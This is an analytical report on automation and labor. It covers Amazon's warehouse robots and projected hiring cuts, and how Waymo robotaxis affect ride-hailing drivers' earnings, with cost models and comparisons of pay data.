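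Most industrial robots lack a sense of touch. When they hit something unexpected, they either stop or push through it, according to Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at Amazon. Neither response is much use in a crowded compartment, where the robot has to push things aside to make room. Amazon's Vulcan robots, introduced in 2025, have sensors that measure how hard they are pushing or gripping. Amazon says they can pick and stow about 75 percent of the types of items it stores. Fortune (2025) notes that picking and stowing are two of the most common jobs in Amazon's warehouses.

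Vulcan has separate systems for stowing and picking. To stow an item, the robot uses cameras to estimate how much room it could make in each compartment. Software then chooses an item that should fit from up to 32 waiting. One machine pulls the elastic bands aside, and an arm slides a thin metal plank into the compartment and pushes the contents over. If the resistance shows there is enough room, small conveyor belts in the gripper feed the new item into the gap. If there isn't, the arm keeps hold of the item and tries another one.

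*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 these robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor. The researchers, who work for Amazon, had observers check 100,000 attempts. About 86 percent succeeded, 9 percent ended with the item still safely in the gripper, and 5 percent caused a defect, most often a dropped item. Every three robots need one person to inspect the incoming goods and feed them to the machines.

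The picking robot is further behind, and far from replacing human pickers. In a trial from January to March 2025, the warehouse software assigned it 6,561 requests, after screening out those that looked too difficult. The robot attempted 5,157 picks and succeeded in 4,690. Park and colleagues report a success rate of over 90 percent, which counts only the attempts. BTW Media, a trade publication, points out that the robot completed just 71.5 percent of its assigned requests. When it can't complete a request, another robot has to carry the pod to a human picker, which adds traffic. The station ran for about six hours each weekday, so the robot completed about a dozen picks per hour.

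Amazon has so far used Vulcan mainly for the lowest rows of the pods and the top rows, which workers can reach only with a stepladder. Hudson and colleagues estimate that people would stow items 4.5 percent faster in the other rows if robots handled the top ones.

### What the internal documents project

According to the New York Times report *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, Amazon's automation team expected the company to avoid more than 160,000 US hires by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers. Executives told the board in 2024 that they hoped to avoid adding to the US workforce while selling twice as many products by 2033, which would mean more than 600,000 fewer hires. The robotics team's ultimate goal is to automate 75 percent of operations, by around 2033 according to Robotics and Automation News (2025).

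Most of the jobs that the Times describes Amazon as replacing do not exist yet. The 600,000 figure is the difference between the workforce Amazon expects to have in 2033 and the one it thinks it would need without the robots. Amazon could carry out the whole plan by hiring fewer people than it otherwise would, without laying off any warehouse workers. Still, 600,000 is more than twice the number of jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the country to add for hand laborers and material movers by 2035.

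If sales double and employment stays the same, the labor needed per item has to fall by half. If it did not fall at all, Amazon would need another 1.2 million American workers, twice the number in the documents. The documents' estimate must therefore either exclude jobs that do not grow with sales, such as many office jobs, or account for efficiency gains that Amazon would make even without the new robots.

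According to the documents, the plan would save $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027 and cost less than $10 billion. At 30 cents an item, saving $12.6 billion over three years would take 14 billion items a year, which is consistent with Hudson and colleagues' statement that Amazon's workers stow more than 14 billion items a year. If the number of avoided hires rises steadily to 160,000 over the three years, the savings come to about $52,500 per job per year. That is roughly what a full-time warehouse worker costs, so nearly all of the expected savings seem to come from labor.

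Lower prices would bring back only a small part of the lost work. If Amazon passed on the whole saving of 30 cents per item, the price of a $20 item would fall by 1.5 percent, which might raise sales by two or three percent. The projected doubling of sales must come almost entirely from other causes.

Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete, reflected the view of one group inside the company and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. It pointed to its plan to hire 250,000 people for the 2025 holiday season but declined to say how many of those jobs would be permanent. Udit Madan, who leads Amazon's worldwide operations, said the company had often used savings from automation to create jobs elsewhere, such as at new delivery depots in rural areas. New depots could offset some of the reduction in warehouse hiring, and a robotics team has an incentive to be optimistic about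 its own robots. But Amazon's reply did not include a different estimate of how many warehouse workers the company would need.

### Shreveport and Stone Mountain

Amazon opened its model for future warehouses in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2024. The building covers more than three million square feet, can store over 30 million items and was the first to combine eight of the company's robot systems. According to the internal documents, automation meant that Amazon employed a quarter fewer people there in the first year than it otherwise would have. With more robots, the company expected to need about half as many workers in 2026 as it would without automation. It planned to copy the design in about 40 other facilities by the end of 2027.

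Shreveport had about 2,000 employees when the Times reported on it. If the robots had cut the number it needed by a quarter, Amazon avoided hiring about 670 people. More than 160 of the 2,000 were robotics technicians, who earned at least $24.45 an hour, while ordinary hourly workers started at $19.50. Amazon estimates that its most advanced sites need 30 percent more employees in maintenance, reliability and engineering, according to Chain Store Age. If this applies to Shreveport's technicians, an ordinary warehouse of the same size would have had about 123 of them, so the robots added fewer than 40 technician jobs.

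Shreveport still gained 2,000 jobs because its warehouse was new. Amazon's warehouse in Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, already had about 4,000 workers when the company began to convert it. An internal analysis projected that the converted building would process 10 percent more items with as many as 1,200 fewer employees, which would reduce the labor per item by about 36 percent. Amazon said the final number could change and that some converted buildings would end up with more employees.

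Amazon planned no layoffs at Stone Mountain and intended to let the workforce shrink as people left. Annual turnover among American warehouse workers was 49 percent in 2021, according to APM Research Lab. At that rate, the warehouse could shrink by 1,200 workers in two years by leaving a little over a third of its vacancies unfilled. The Times spoke to a 28-year-old man who lived nearby and had passed Amazon's first screening but could not get an appointment for the final step. He did not know about the plan to reduce staff and had not seen a job listing at the warehouse for five months.

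### What has happened since

Amazon's total employment has stayed roughly flat. The company had about 1.56 million employees worldwide in mid-2025, according to The Independent, and the Chinese news site iFeng (2026) reports that its annual report for 2025 gives more than 1.5 million. Meanwhile, its robots have increased from about 750,000 in late 2024 to one million in June 2025 and perhaps 1.5 million by November 2026. The last figure is the upper end of the range in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026).

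Flat employment is consistent with the plan, but it doesn't prove that the robots caused it. Amazon hired at an extraordinary rate during the pandemic and has tried to cut costs since, so its growth might have slowed even without the robots. The worldwide total also includes office staff. *They come in with an energy and excitement, a new view on* (Hale, 2026) mentions the 16,000 jobs that Amazon cut earlier in 2026, but those were corporate jobs, so they are not evidence of warehouse layoffs.

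Amazon planned to hire more than 300,000 people for the 2026 holidays, 20 percent more than the year before (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon plans record 300k holiday hires as the rest of retail pulls*), so it still needs many people when orders peak. This is consistent with the plan, because Amazon's internal documents show that it expected the converted Stone Mountain warehouse to rely more on temporary workers. Amazon could hire more people each December while employing fewer throughout the year.

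Progress has been uneven. Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in October 2025 but had stopped using it in its operations by February 2026, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025). Amazon still expects to more than double its number of robotic arms in 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027. If Vulcan spreads only then, most of the 160,000 avoided hires would have to come from better storage, packing and sorting systems. The 2033 target depends much more on robots that can pick and stow.

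*Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026), which draws on a visit by Business Insider, reports that automation at a large warehouse in Tracy, California, has given workers more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting to do and has not made them redundant. A visit can show how the work has changed, but not how many people the warehouse would have employed without the robots.

Employment in American warehousing and storage rose from about 1.3 million in early 2020 to more than 1.9 million in 2022 and was somewhat lower in 2025. The timing suggests that the end of the pandemic boom in online shopping explains much of the decline. Robots may also have contributed, but the national totals don't show how much.

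### Does a stowing robot pay for itself?

Amazon does not publish what its robots cost, so the price and upkeep in this example are guesses. The example uses a group of three stowing robots. Each costs $300,000, including its conveyors and storage rack, and upkeep is 10 percent of that price per year. The speeds and defect rate come from Hudson and colleagues, who also say the robots must be able to run for more than 20 hours a day, every day. At 20 hours a day, each robot would run for 7,300 hours a year.

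The three robots each stow 224 items an hour, or 672 in total, which would take a person 2.77 hours. One person has to feed the robots, so each hour of operation saves 1.77 hours of work. Together, the robots also cause about 38 defects an hour. If a worker needs one minute to deal with each defect, the saving falls to 1.14 hours. APM Research Lab gives an average warehouse wage of $22.48 an hour. Adding a fifth for payroll taxes and benefits, as in the self-checkout example, brings this to $26.98.

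The table compares this performance with two improved scenarios. In the second row, defects fall to 1 percent of the items stowed. In the third, the speed also rises to the designers' target of 300 items an hour, on the assumption that one person can still feed three robots.

| Performance | Hours of work saved per year | Labor cost saved | Saving after upkeep | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
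| 224 items an hour, current defects | 8,300 | $223,600 | $133,600 | 6.7 years |
| 224 items an hour, 1% defects | 12,100 | $325,600 | $235,600 | 3.8 years |
| 300 items an hour, 1% defects | 18,600 | $502,900 | $412,900 | 2.2 years |

At their March 2025 performance, the robots would be a poor investment at this price. If they met the target, they would be a very good one, and the three robots would replace about nine full-time jobs instead of four. Reducing defects alone would shorten the payback time by almost three years. Fairly small technical improvements could therefore lead Amazon to move quickly from a few test sites to widespread use. At half the assumed price and upkeep, even the current robots would pay for themselves in less than three years.

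### Injuries, pace and pay

The best research on how warehouse robots affect workers concerns injuries. *Lucy and the chocolate factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2024) compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. The data covered more than 140 American sites from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Robots were associated with 40 percent fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones, which cause people to miss work. But they were associated with 77 percent more minor injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, after which workers often move to lighter duties.

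Workers who no longer walk long distances or lift heavy loads have fewer serious accidents, but they repeat the same movements more often, which can cause minor injuries. The researchers attribute at least part of the increase in minor injuries to a faster pace of work. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) also describes their analysis of thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at sites with robots found the work less physically exhausting, but some said they had to pick two to three times as many items an hour, and some described burnout or "zoning out".

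The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found higher injury rates at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its others in data from 2017 to 2020. This can be true even though severe injuries fell. Given the changes that Burtch and colleagues found, total injuries rise if minor ones initially make up more than about a third of them. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), Amazon called such findings flawed and outdated. The company said that since 2019 its worldwide rate of recorded incidents had fallen by 43 percent and its rate of injuries that caused missed work by 70 percent. Those figures suggest that its workplaces have become safer overall, but they do not compare sites with and without robots.

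The study's data end before Amazon began testing Robin in 2021, so the results describe robots that carry shelves. Robotic arms could have different effects. Vulcan takes over the stepladder work, which should prevent some falls, but workers who stow only at waist height may repeat the same movement even more often.

There is less evidence on jobs and pay. If pickers handle two to three times as many items an hour, each order needs half to two-thirds less picking time. Yet Amazon's American workforce more than tripled between 2018 and 2025, while these robots were spreading, because sales grew much faster than labor per item fell. Under the new plan, Amazon expects labor per item to fall as fast as sales rise. Shreveport's technicians earn about 25 percent more than the starting wage for ordinary workers, but they make up only 8 percent of its staff. There seems to be no good estimate of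 how robots have affected the pay of pickers and stowers.

### Smaller warehouses and humanoid robots

Other companies can already buy robots that carry shelves. More than 30 suppliers offered such systems by 2019, according to *Order allocation, rack allocation and rack sequencing for pickers in a mobile rack environment* (2019). Findings about these robots at Amazon should apply reasonably well to other online retailers that pick small orders from a wide range of products. Those retailers are less likely to match the savings Amazon expects from its newest systems, because Amazon designs the robots, software and buildings together and can spread the development costs over billions of items.

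The savings also depend on how many hours the robots run. If a smaller company bought the three stowing robots from the example but ran them for only one shift, or 2,080 hours a year, they would save only about $143,300 a year in labor, even at the target speed. They would take 17 years to pay for themselves if upkeep stayed the same and 9 years if it halved. Such a company would do better to rent robots or wait for cheaper ones. Daron Acemoglu told the Times that once Amazon works out how to automate profitably, "it will spread to others, too". That is plausible for large rivals such as Walmart, but smaller warehouses will probably follow much later.

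Humanoid robots could suit smaller warehouses because they can, in principle, work in buildings designed for people. So far they have done little warehouse work. None of the eight systems at Shreveport is humanoid. In 2023 Amazon began testing Digit, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics, to move empty totes. In the best-documented commercial deployment, the logistics company GXO has used Digit since 2024 to move totes at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Agility announced in November 2025 that the robots there had moved more than 100,000 totes. At an assumed rate of 200 totes an hour, a person could move 100,000 in 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

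## Waymo and ride-hailing drivers in American cities

Ride-hailing drivers, most of whom are contractors, are likely to feel the effect of robotaxis first in their earnings, whereas Amazon can shrink its warehouse staff by leaving vacancies unfilled. Most of the American evidence comes from cities served by Waymo, the country's leading robotaxi company, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

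### How far the service has spread

Waymo ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Some counts are lower, probably because they combine neighboring cities. Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas, including Los Angeles and Nashville (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

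| Date | Waymo rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| Early 2026 | about 400,000 |
| November 2026 | more than 500,000 |

The first two counts come from *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (Harvey, 2025), the third from Quartz, and the last from *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026). Rides doubled about every five months until April 2025, then took roughly 19 months to double again. Early in 2026 Waymo expected to pass a million weekly rides by the end of the year, but in November it was providing little more than half that number.

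California publishes better figures than Waymo does. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50 percent more than a year earlier but only 8 percent more than the weekly peak in April. Waymo's cars drove 18 percent more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second, but gave 3 percent fewer rides. The share of miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1 to 47.9 percent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been driving around new territory before it opened, or that a pause in freeway service may have left cars in the wrong places. If rides are limited by demand, the number of cars will overstate how many passengers human drivers are losing.

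Waymo does not publish exact fleet figures, according to Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026). *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* gives a spring 2026 estimate of about 3,000 vehicles, which together drove more than 4 million miles a week. That is roughly 190 miles and 19 rides per car per day.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then continued its city-street service but paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all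 US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

In an earlier pause, Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. Its California rides averaged 288,000 a week in July and August, 13 percent below the April peak. Some of that drop may have had other causes, but a freeway ban probably sends some passengers back to human drivers, especially for long trips.

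Tesla, Amazon's Zoox, May Mobility and Avride also carry paying passengers in American cities. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* describes a San Francisco price comparison by the fare-comparison company Obi, in which Tesla's average ride cost $8.17 and Lyft's cost $15.47, but Tesla customers waited more than 15 minutes for a car. Waymo charged 12.7 percent more than Uber and 27.3 percent more than Lyft, or about $19.70 for an average ride. Its premium had been 30 to 40 percent in mid-2025. Waymo has taken passengers without undercutting human drivers on price. KQED's *Waymo Continues To Increase Its Footprint In Los Angeles* reported in October 2025 that more people in San Francisco were ordering Waymos than Lyfts.

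### What a robotaxi mile costs

Removing the driver saves the largest cost of a taxi ride, but a robotaxi still needs paid staff. For *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) observed existing robotaxis, interviewed 27 experts, and modeled the costs of a robotaxi service and a traditional taxi service. They found that labor remains a significant cost for robotaxis, but that robotaxis still cost less to operate than traditional taxis. The results depended most on how many miles each car drives in a year and how much of the time it carries passengers.

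The example below shows why. It assumes a car that drives 70,000 miles a year, about the average for Waymo's fleet in spring 2026. Most of the dollar amounts are guesses, because Waymo does not publish its costs.

| Cost | Assumption | Per car per year |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and sensors | $100,000, lasting five years | $20,000 |
| Cleaning, charging and inspection | 0.4 of a depot worker, at $43,000 | $17,200 |
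| Repairs, tires and depot rent | | $10,000 |
| Insurance | 10 cents a mile | $7,000 |
| Electricity | 8 cents a mile | $5,600 |
| Remote assistance | 343 stops | $2,000 |
| Total | | $61,800 |

The depot worker's cost is the median pay of a vehicle cleaner plus a fifth for payroll taxes and benefits. The estimate for remote assistance uses the California data, in which stopped cars needed help from a worker at a screen 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. If each stop takes three minutes and the staff are busy a quarter of the time, a car needs about 69 hours of staff time a year. The insurance estimate is particularly uncertain, but a good safety record should lower the cost. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

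The total comes to 88 cents per mile driven, but passengers pay only for the miles they ride. In California, they were aboard for 52 percent of the distance in the third quarter, which works out to $1.70 per passenger mile. At the second quarter's 59 percent, the cost is $1.50. If the car drove half as far each year, the cost per passenger mile would rise to about $2.70, because the company would spread the cost of the vehicle and the depot staff over fewer miles. Halving the price of the vehicle would save less than 30 cents.

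Passengers pay about $3.25 a mile for human-driven rides, according to Gridwise (2026), which tracks ride-hailing drivers' earnings. The gap between that fare and the example robotaxi's cost per mile is not profit, because the example leaves out engineering, mapping, customer service and head-office costs. Gridwise also cites S&P Global projections that robotaxis will probably have to charge close to $1 a mile to be profitable at scale. For the example car to cost less than that, Waymo would have to halve both the vehicle's price and the depot labor per car, and carry passengers for 65 percent of the distance driven. *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Waymo had about 300 of its cheaper new model, the Ojai, in commercial service by August.

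### Who works on the cars

Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a shift from traditional taxis to robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76 percent, though the remaining jobs would tend to pay more. Kaplan explains in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) that the new roles include remote operators, customer support and maintenance staff, and incident response coordinators.

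Their range implies roughly 0.4 to 0.7 support jobs per car. A Waymo car gave about 133 rides a week in early 2026. If a full-time driver gives two rides an hour for 40 hours, each car does the work of 1.7 drivers, and the support jobs offset 24 to 43 percent of the driving jobs lost. A fleet of 3,000 cars would displace about 5,000 full-time drivers and employ 1,200 to 2,150 support workers. These figures are only a rough guide to ride-hailing because they assume that every passenger would otherwise have taken a human-driven car and use a ratio for traditional taxis.

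Lyft runs a depot for Waymo in Nashville, where staff, some of them former Lyft drivers, inspect, charge and clean the cars and check their tires. One former driver told Business Insider that he strongly preferred the depot, partly for its regular hours. Another missed the passengers but liked the depot work more. Landymore (2026) notes in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* that Lyft arranged these interviews. Lyft and Waymo planned to open a second Nashville depot in October with about 70 full-time workers, half of them former drivers. At the ratio above, 70 people could look after 100 to 175 cars, or more if the remote staff work elsewhere.

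Depot jobs offer steady employment, unlike driving for an app, but someone who drives ten hours a week around another job cannot easily switch to fixed shifts. Depot work can also be unpleasant. One worker told the Bay Area Current about finding human feces in the cars (Reist, *Cleaning Up Poop*, 2026). Waymo's cars have created some casual work too. Gig workers earn money by closing doors that passengers left open, and up to $80 for towing a stranded car, but they can spend as much as an hour looking for the car, according to Fortune (2026).

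### Can platforms with human drivers compete?

Daehoon Noh, Tunay Tunca and Yi Xu think Uber and Lyft are harder to replace than the cost of a driverless mile suggests. In *Evolution of Ride Services*, they model competition between a ride-hailing platform and a robotaxi company. In their model, the platform often ends up with more customers and higher profits in large markets, even if its costs are higher.

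Ride-hailing platforms have an edge over robotaxi companies partly because they are more flexible, Tunca argues in Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026). A platform that wants more cars on the road can attract drivers within days by taking a smaller commission, while a robotaxi company has to buy vehicles. The platform also risks less in a price war because, although its revenue falls with fares, it has no fleet standing idle. Tunca adds that robotaxi firms do not yet have the large cost savings they would need to overcome these advantages.

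This argument is more reassuring for Uber's shareholders than for its drivers. Uber avoids the risk of owning cars because its drivers own them, and drivers still have to make their loan payments when fares fall. A platform can also survive by dispatching robotaxis, and passengers in Atlanta already order Waymos through the Uber app.

Economists usually model fleets that mix human drivers and driverless cars by assuming that people drive only if they expect to earn more than they could elsewhere, according to *To Own or Not to Own?* (2026). Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin applied this assumption to New York, using data on 1.1 million trips from January 2020. In their model, a platform that has paid for driverless cars gives them the best trips to keep them busy. Human drivers then earn less, and some quit before there are enough driverless cars to replace them. With 13,000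 human drivers, 93 percent of people who requested a ride got one, compared with 84 percent with 9,000 driverless cars and no human drivers. Service fell by about 5 percent in Times Square but by 13 percent in Stapleton, on Staten Island, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum*.

The Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that human drivers and robotaxis complement each other and that a platform offering both can lower prices while still providing earnings for drivers. This makes some sense because robotaxis are expensive to buy and cheap to run, so a company might buy enough for a normal afternoon and rely on human drivers for Friday nights. Drivers would then be left with the busiest hours, which pay well but don't add up to a full-time job.

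Cheaper rides could attract enough new passengers to help drivers, but *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing* (Lian and van Ryzin, 2025) shows that driverless cars can raise fares. Dispatching works best with many cars in one system, because the nearest car is then closer to the passenger. If a single robotaxi company runs its own app, it splits the market and makes both services less efficient. San Francisco and Los Angeles resemble this case more than Atlanta does. *Ride-Hailing Platforms* (Siddiq and Taylor, 2022) finds that drivers and riders, taken together, lose from driverless cars only if those cars are expensive. Because this result combines the two groups, drivers could still lose if riders gain more than drivers lose.

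### Three sets of figures on drivers' pay

Gridwise has published three analyses of human drivers' pay in robotaxi cities, and they seem to contradict each other. In the first, hourly pay fell between July 2024 and July 2025 in all four robotaxi cities studied and rose slightly nationwide, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. Gridwise's *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?* shows a different pattern for monthly pay. Dividing monthly pay by hourly pay gives a rough estimate of how drivers' hours changed.

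| | Hourly pay | Monthly pay | Implied change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | +7.8% | +16% |
| Austin | −5.3% | −7.0% | −2% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −18.4% | −14% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −9.0% | −5% |
| United States | +1.0% | +8.0% | +7% |

San Francisco's drivers seem to have made up for lower hourly pay by working longer, while drivers in Los Angeles worked less and lost nearly a fifth of their monthly income.

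The causes also seem to differ between cities. Trips per hour fell by 9.9 percent in Los Angeles and 5.1 percent in San Francisco, compared with 2.7 percent nationwide, which is what competition from robotaxis should produce. But in Austin and Phoenix trips per hour rose by about 1 percent, and drivers earned less because each trip paid less. Platforms had cut incentive payments per trip by 47 percent nationwide and by more than 64 percent in Phoenix. Austin had only about 100 Waymos at the time, too few to explain much of a 5 percent fall in pay.

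The second analysis, published in January 2026, covered data through the end of 2025 and added Atlanta. Drivers in the five robotaxi cities completed 5.3 percent fewer trips per hour than a year earlier, compared with 2.6 percent fewer nationwide. Hourly pay fell in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco but rose about 2 percent nationwide. Pay per trip rose slightly in most of the robotaxi cities, according to Quartz. The share of time drivers in these cities spent with a passenger fell by 2.5 percent, only slightly more than the 2.1 percent decline nationwide.

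The third analysis, Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, compared the second quarter of 2024 with the second quarter of 2026 and focused on the platforms' share of the fare. That share fell by 17.6 percent in the five cities and rose by 6.9 percent in the rest of the country. In San Francisco it fell from 19.0 to 10.2 percent, and drivers earned 16 percent more per quarter. In Los Angeles, however, drivers worked less and earned less overall, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026).

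Much of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing hourly pay with monthly or quarterly pay. San Francisco already had lower hourly pay and higher monthly pay in 2025, so a 16 percent rise in quarterly pay by 2026 could reflect longer hours, better pay per trip or both, and does not by itself mean that driving had become more rewarding. The rise also covers two years, so if prices rose by 3 percent a year, it would be about 9 percent after inflation. Drivers who work longer hours also pay for more fuel.

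### What could explain the changes

Platforms may have accepted lower fees to keep their drivers, which is how Noh and colleagues expect them to compete. The median fee in San Francisco fell from $3.10 to $1.64 per trip, while the median price for riders stayed at $16.95. If drivers received the whole difference, their pay per trip rose by up to 11 percent, which would account for most of the 16 percent.

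The other cities fit this explanation less well. Waymo already had more than 600 cars in Los Angeles in October 2025, yet the platforms' share fell by only 3.3 percent there. In Atlanta it fell by 28.7 percent, although Uber offers Waymo's cars there and so has less reason to compete with them. In the five cities, bonuses also rose from $0.50 to $1.43 per trip while incentives fell from $0.41 to $0.18, which could be part of a wider redesign of driver pay.

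Another possibility is that part-time drivers left. Suppose a city has 50 drivers who earn $2,000 a quarter and 50 who earn $12,000, for an average of $7,000. If 18 of the part-timers quit, the average rises 16 percent, to about $8,100, though no driver earns more than before. This could explain San Francisco's gain, but in Los Angeles average earnings fell, so either few part-timers quit there or the remaining drivers lost a lot of work. Gridwise would have to follow the same drivers over time to find out.

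Robotaxis might also attract people who would otherwise have walked, driven or stayed at home. *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026), by the market research company YipitData, used emailed receipts to study 268 Uber customers who began using Waymo in the second half of 2025. Their total rides per person rose from 22.8 in the first half of 2025 to 25.3 in the first half of 2026. Their Uber trips fell by 13.8 percent, but Uber trips also fell by 13.2 percent among 9,493 customers in the same markets who never used Waymo. Taken at face value, these figures imply that Waymo took almost no trips from Uber.

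That conclusion would be too strong. People may have tried Waymo because they had begun to travel more, in which case they would have taken more Uber rides if Waymo hadn't been available. The sample of 268 people is also small. If individual changes in Uber use had a standard deviation of 15 trips, the margin of error would be about 1.8 trips, compared with a measured fall of 2.6. The people in the sample were unusually heavy users, and the analysis leaves out Waymo rides booked through Uber. Still, it gives a reason not to count every Waymo ride as one that a driver lost.

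Other local events affected the same figures. Protests in Los Angeles reduced Waymo's ridership in the summer of 2025, according to an analysis that Hubbard cites, and they may have hurt human drivers' business too, which would make July 2025 a bad month to end a comparison. Rising gas prices don't reduce the pay that Gridwise measures, but they reduce what drivers keep and may lead some to quit. Platforms' own decisions also matter. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) describes a change at Lyft, not involving robotaxis, that led drivers to work more, which led passengers to open the app and complete bookings more often.

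Gridwise says its comparison of five large cities with the rest of the country can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other market factors. The comparison is a weak form of difference-in-differences, because pay in San Francisco might have diverged from the national trend without Waymo. Robotaxis have probably reduced trips per hour in San Francisco and Los Angeles, since the decline was larger there than elsewhere and Waymo has many cars in both cities. The effect on pay is much less certain, because platforms changed fees and bonuses at the same time.

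The freeway restrictions offer a better test because they suddenly took robotaxis off many long trips, for reasons unrelated to drivers' pay. If robotaxis reduce earnings, drivers' pay on those trips should have improved relative to pay on short trips in the same cities, both between May and July 2026 and after November 11. Gridwise or the platforms could check this with data they already have.

The effect on the national workforce must still be small. If a full-time driver gives 80 rides a week, Waymo's half a million weekly rides equal the work of about 6,250 full-time drivers, or 3 percent of the 204,200 taxi and ride-hailing jobs in the official count. But Waymo's rides are concentrated in a few places. Its 357,000 weekly rides in California equal the work of about 4,500 full-time drivers.

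In September 2026, Uber announced that it would cut 3,300 jobs, nearly 10 percent of its workforce, as competition from robotaxis grew (Gunn, 2026, *Uber to lay off 3,300 employees as competition with robotaxis grow*). The layoffs are not evidence of lost driving work, because they were staff jobs and Uber does not count its about 8.8 million drivers and couriers worldwide as employees.

### Drivers' accounts from Atlanta and Austin

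Drivers often describe much larger losses than Gridwise reports. In Austin, some experienced drivers told The Rideshare Guy that their earnings had fallen by 30 to 40 percent in a year, and almost all of those interviewed considered Waymo's arrival the turning point. In Atlanta, members of the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union complain of lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo began service there in June 2025. Liza Ramsey of the union said that the union had no hard data and relied on earnings screenshots that drivers share in a group chat (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*).

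Robotaxis are unlikely to have caused most of these losses, because Waymo's Atlanta service is small. By late August 2026 its cars had driven about 5.4 million miles there, an average of fewer than 90,000 a week. Even if every mile had carried a passenger and rides were as long as in California, that would be about 20,000 rides a week, or the work of about 260 full-time drivers. Atlanta was also not among the three cities where Gridwise found lower hourly pay in late 2025.

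The drivers could still be right about their own losses, which would not show up in averages if Waymo concentrates on the neighborhoods where those drivers used to find passengers. But a driver who gets fewer trips cannot tell whether the cause is a robotaxi, a new driver or a change in the app. People who have lost income are also more likely to post their earnings or agree to an interview.

### Rules that protect drivers

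In California, state agencies decide whether robotaxis may operate. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues the permits, and the Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion across 18 counties in August 2026. San Diego's transit board had voted almost unanimously in January to oppose expansion without local regulation, according to the blog post *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026), but Waymo opened there in September. Local opposition therefore has limited force unless the state agrees. The freeway ban was a safety measure, but it may have helped drivers' business more than any rule meant to protect them.

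Drivers in Atlanta rallied in July and circulated a petition for regulation (95.5 WSB, *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta*, 2026). In August their union asked the city council for a fee of $0.50 to $1.00 on each robotaxi ride to pay for retraining and other help for drivers. At 20,000 rides a week, the fee would raise between $0.5 million and $1 million a year, which could retrain some drivers but would do little to replace lost income. It would add at most about 5 percent to a fare like Waymo's average in San Francisco, so it would not slow the service much.

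The union also wants to keep robotaxis from picking up passengers at Atlanta's airport. A ban would protect a dependable source of fares for drivers as long as it lasted, but passengers who prefer a robotaxi couldn't take one from the airport. Other airports have started to allow robotaxis. San Antonio's began allowing Waymo rides in October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

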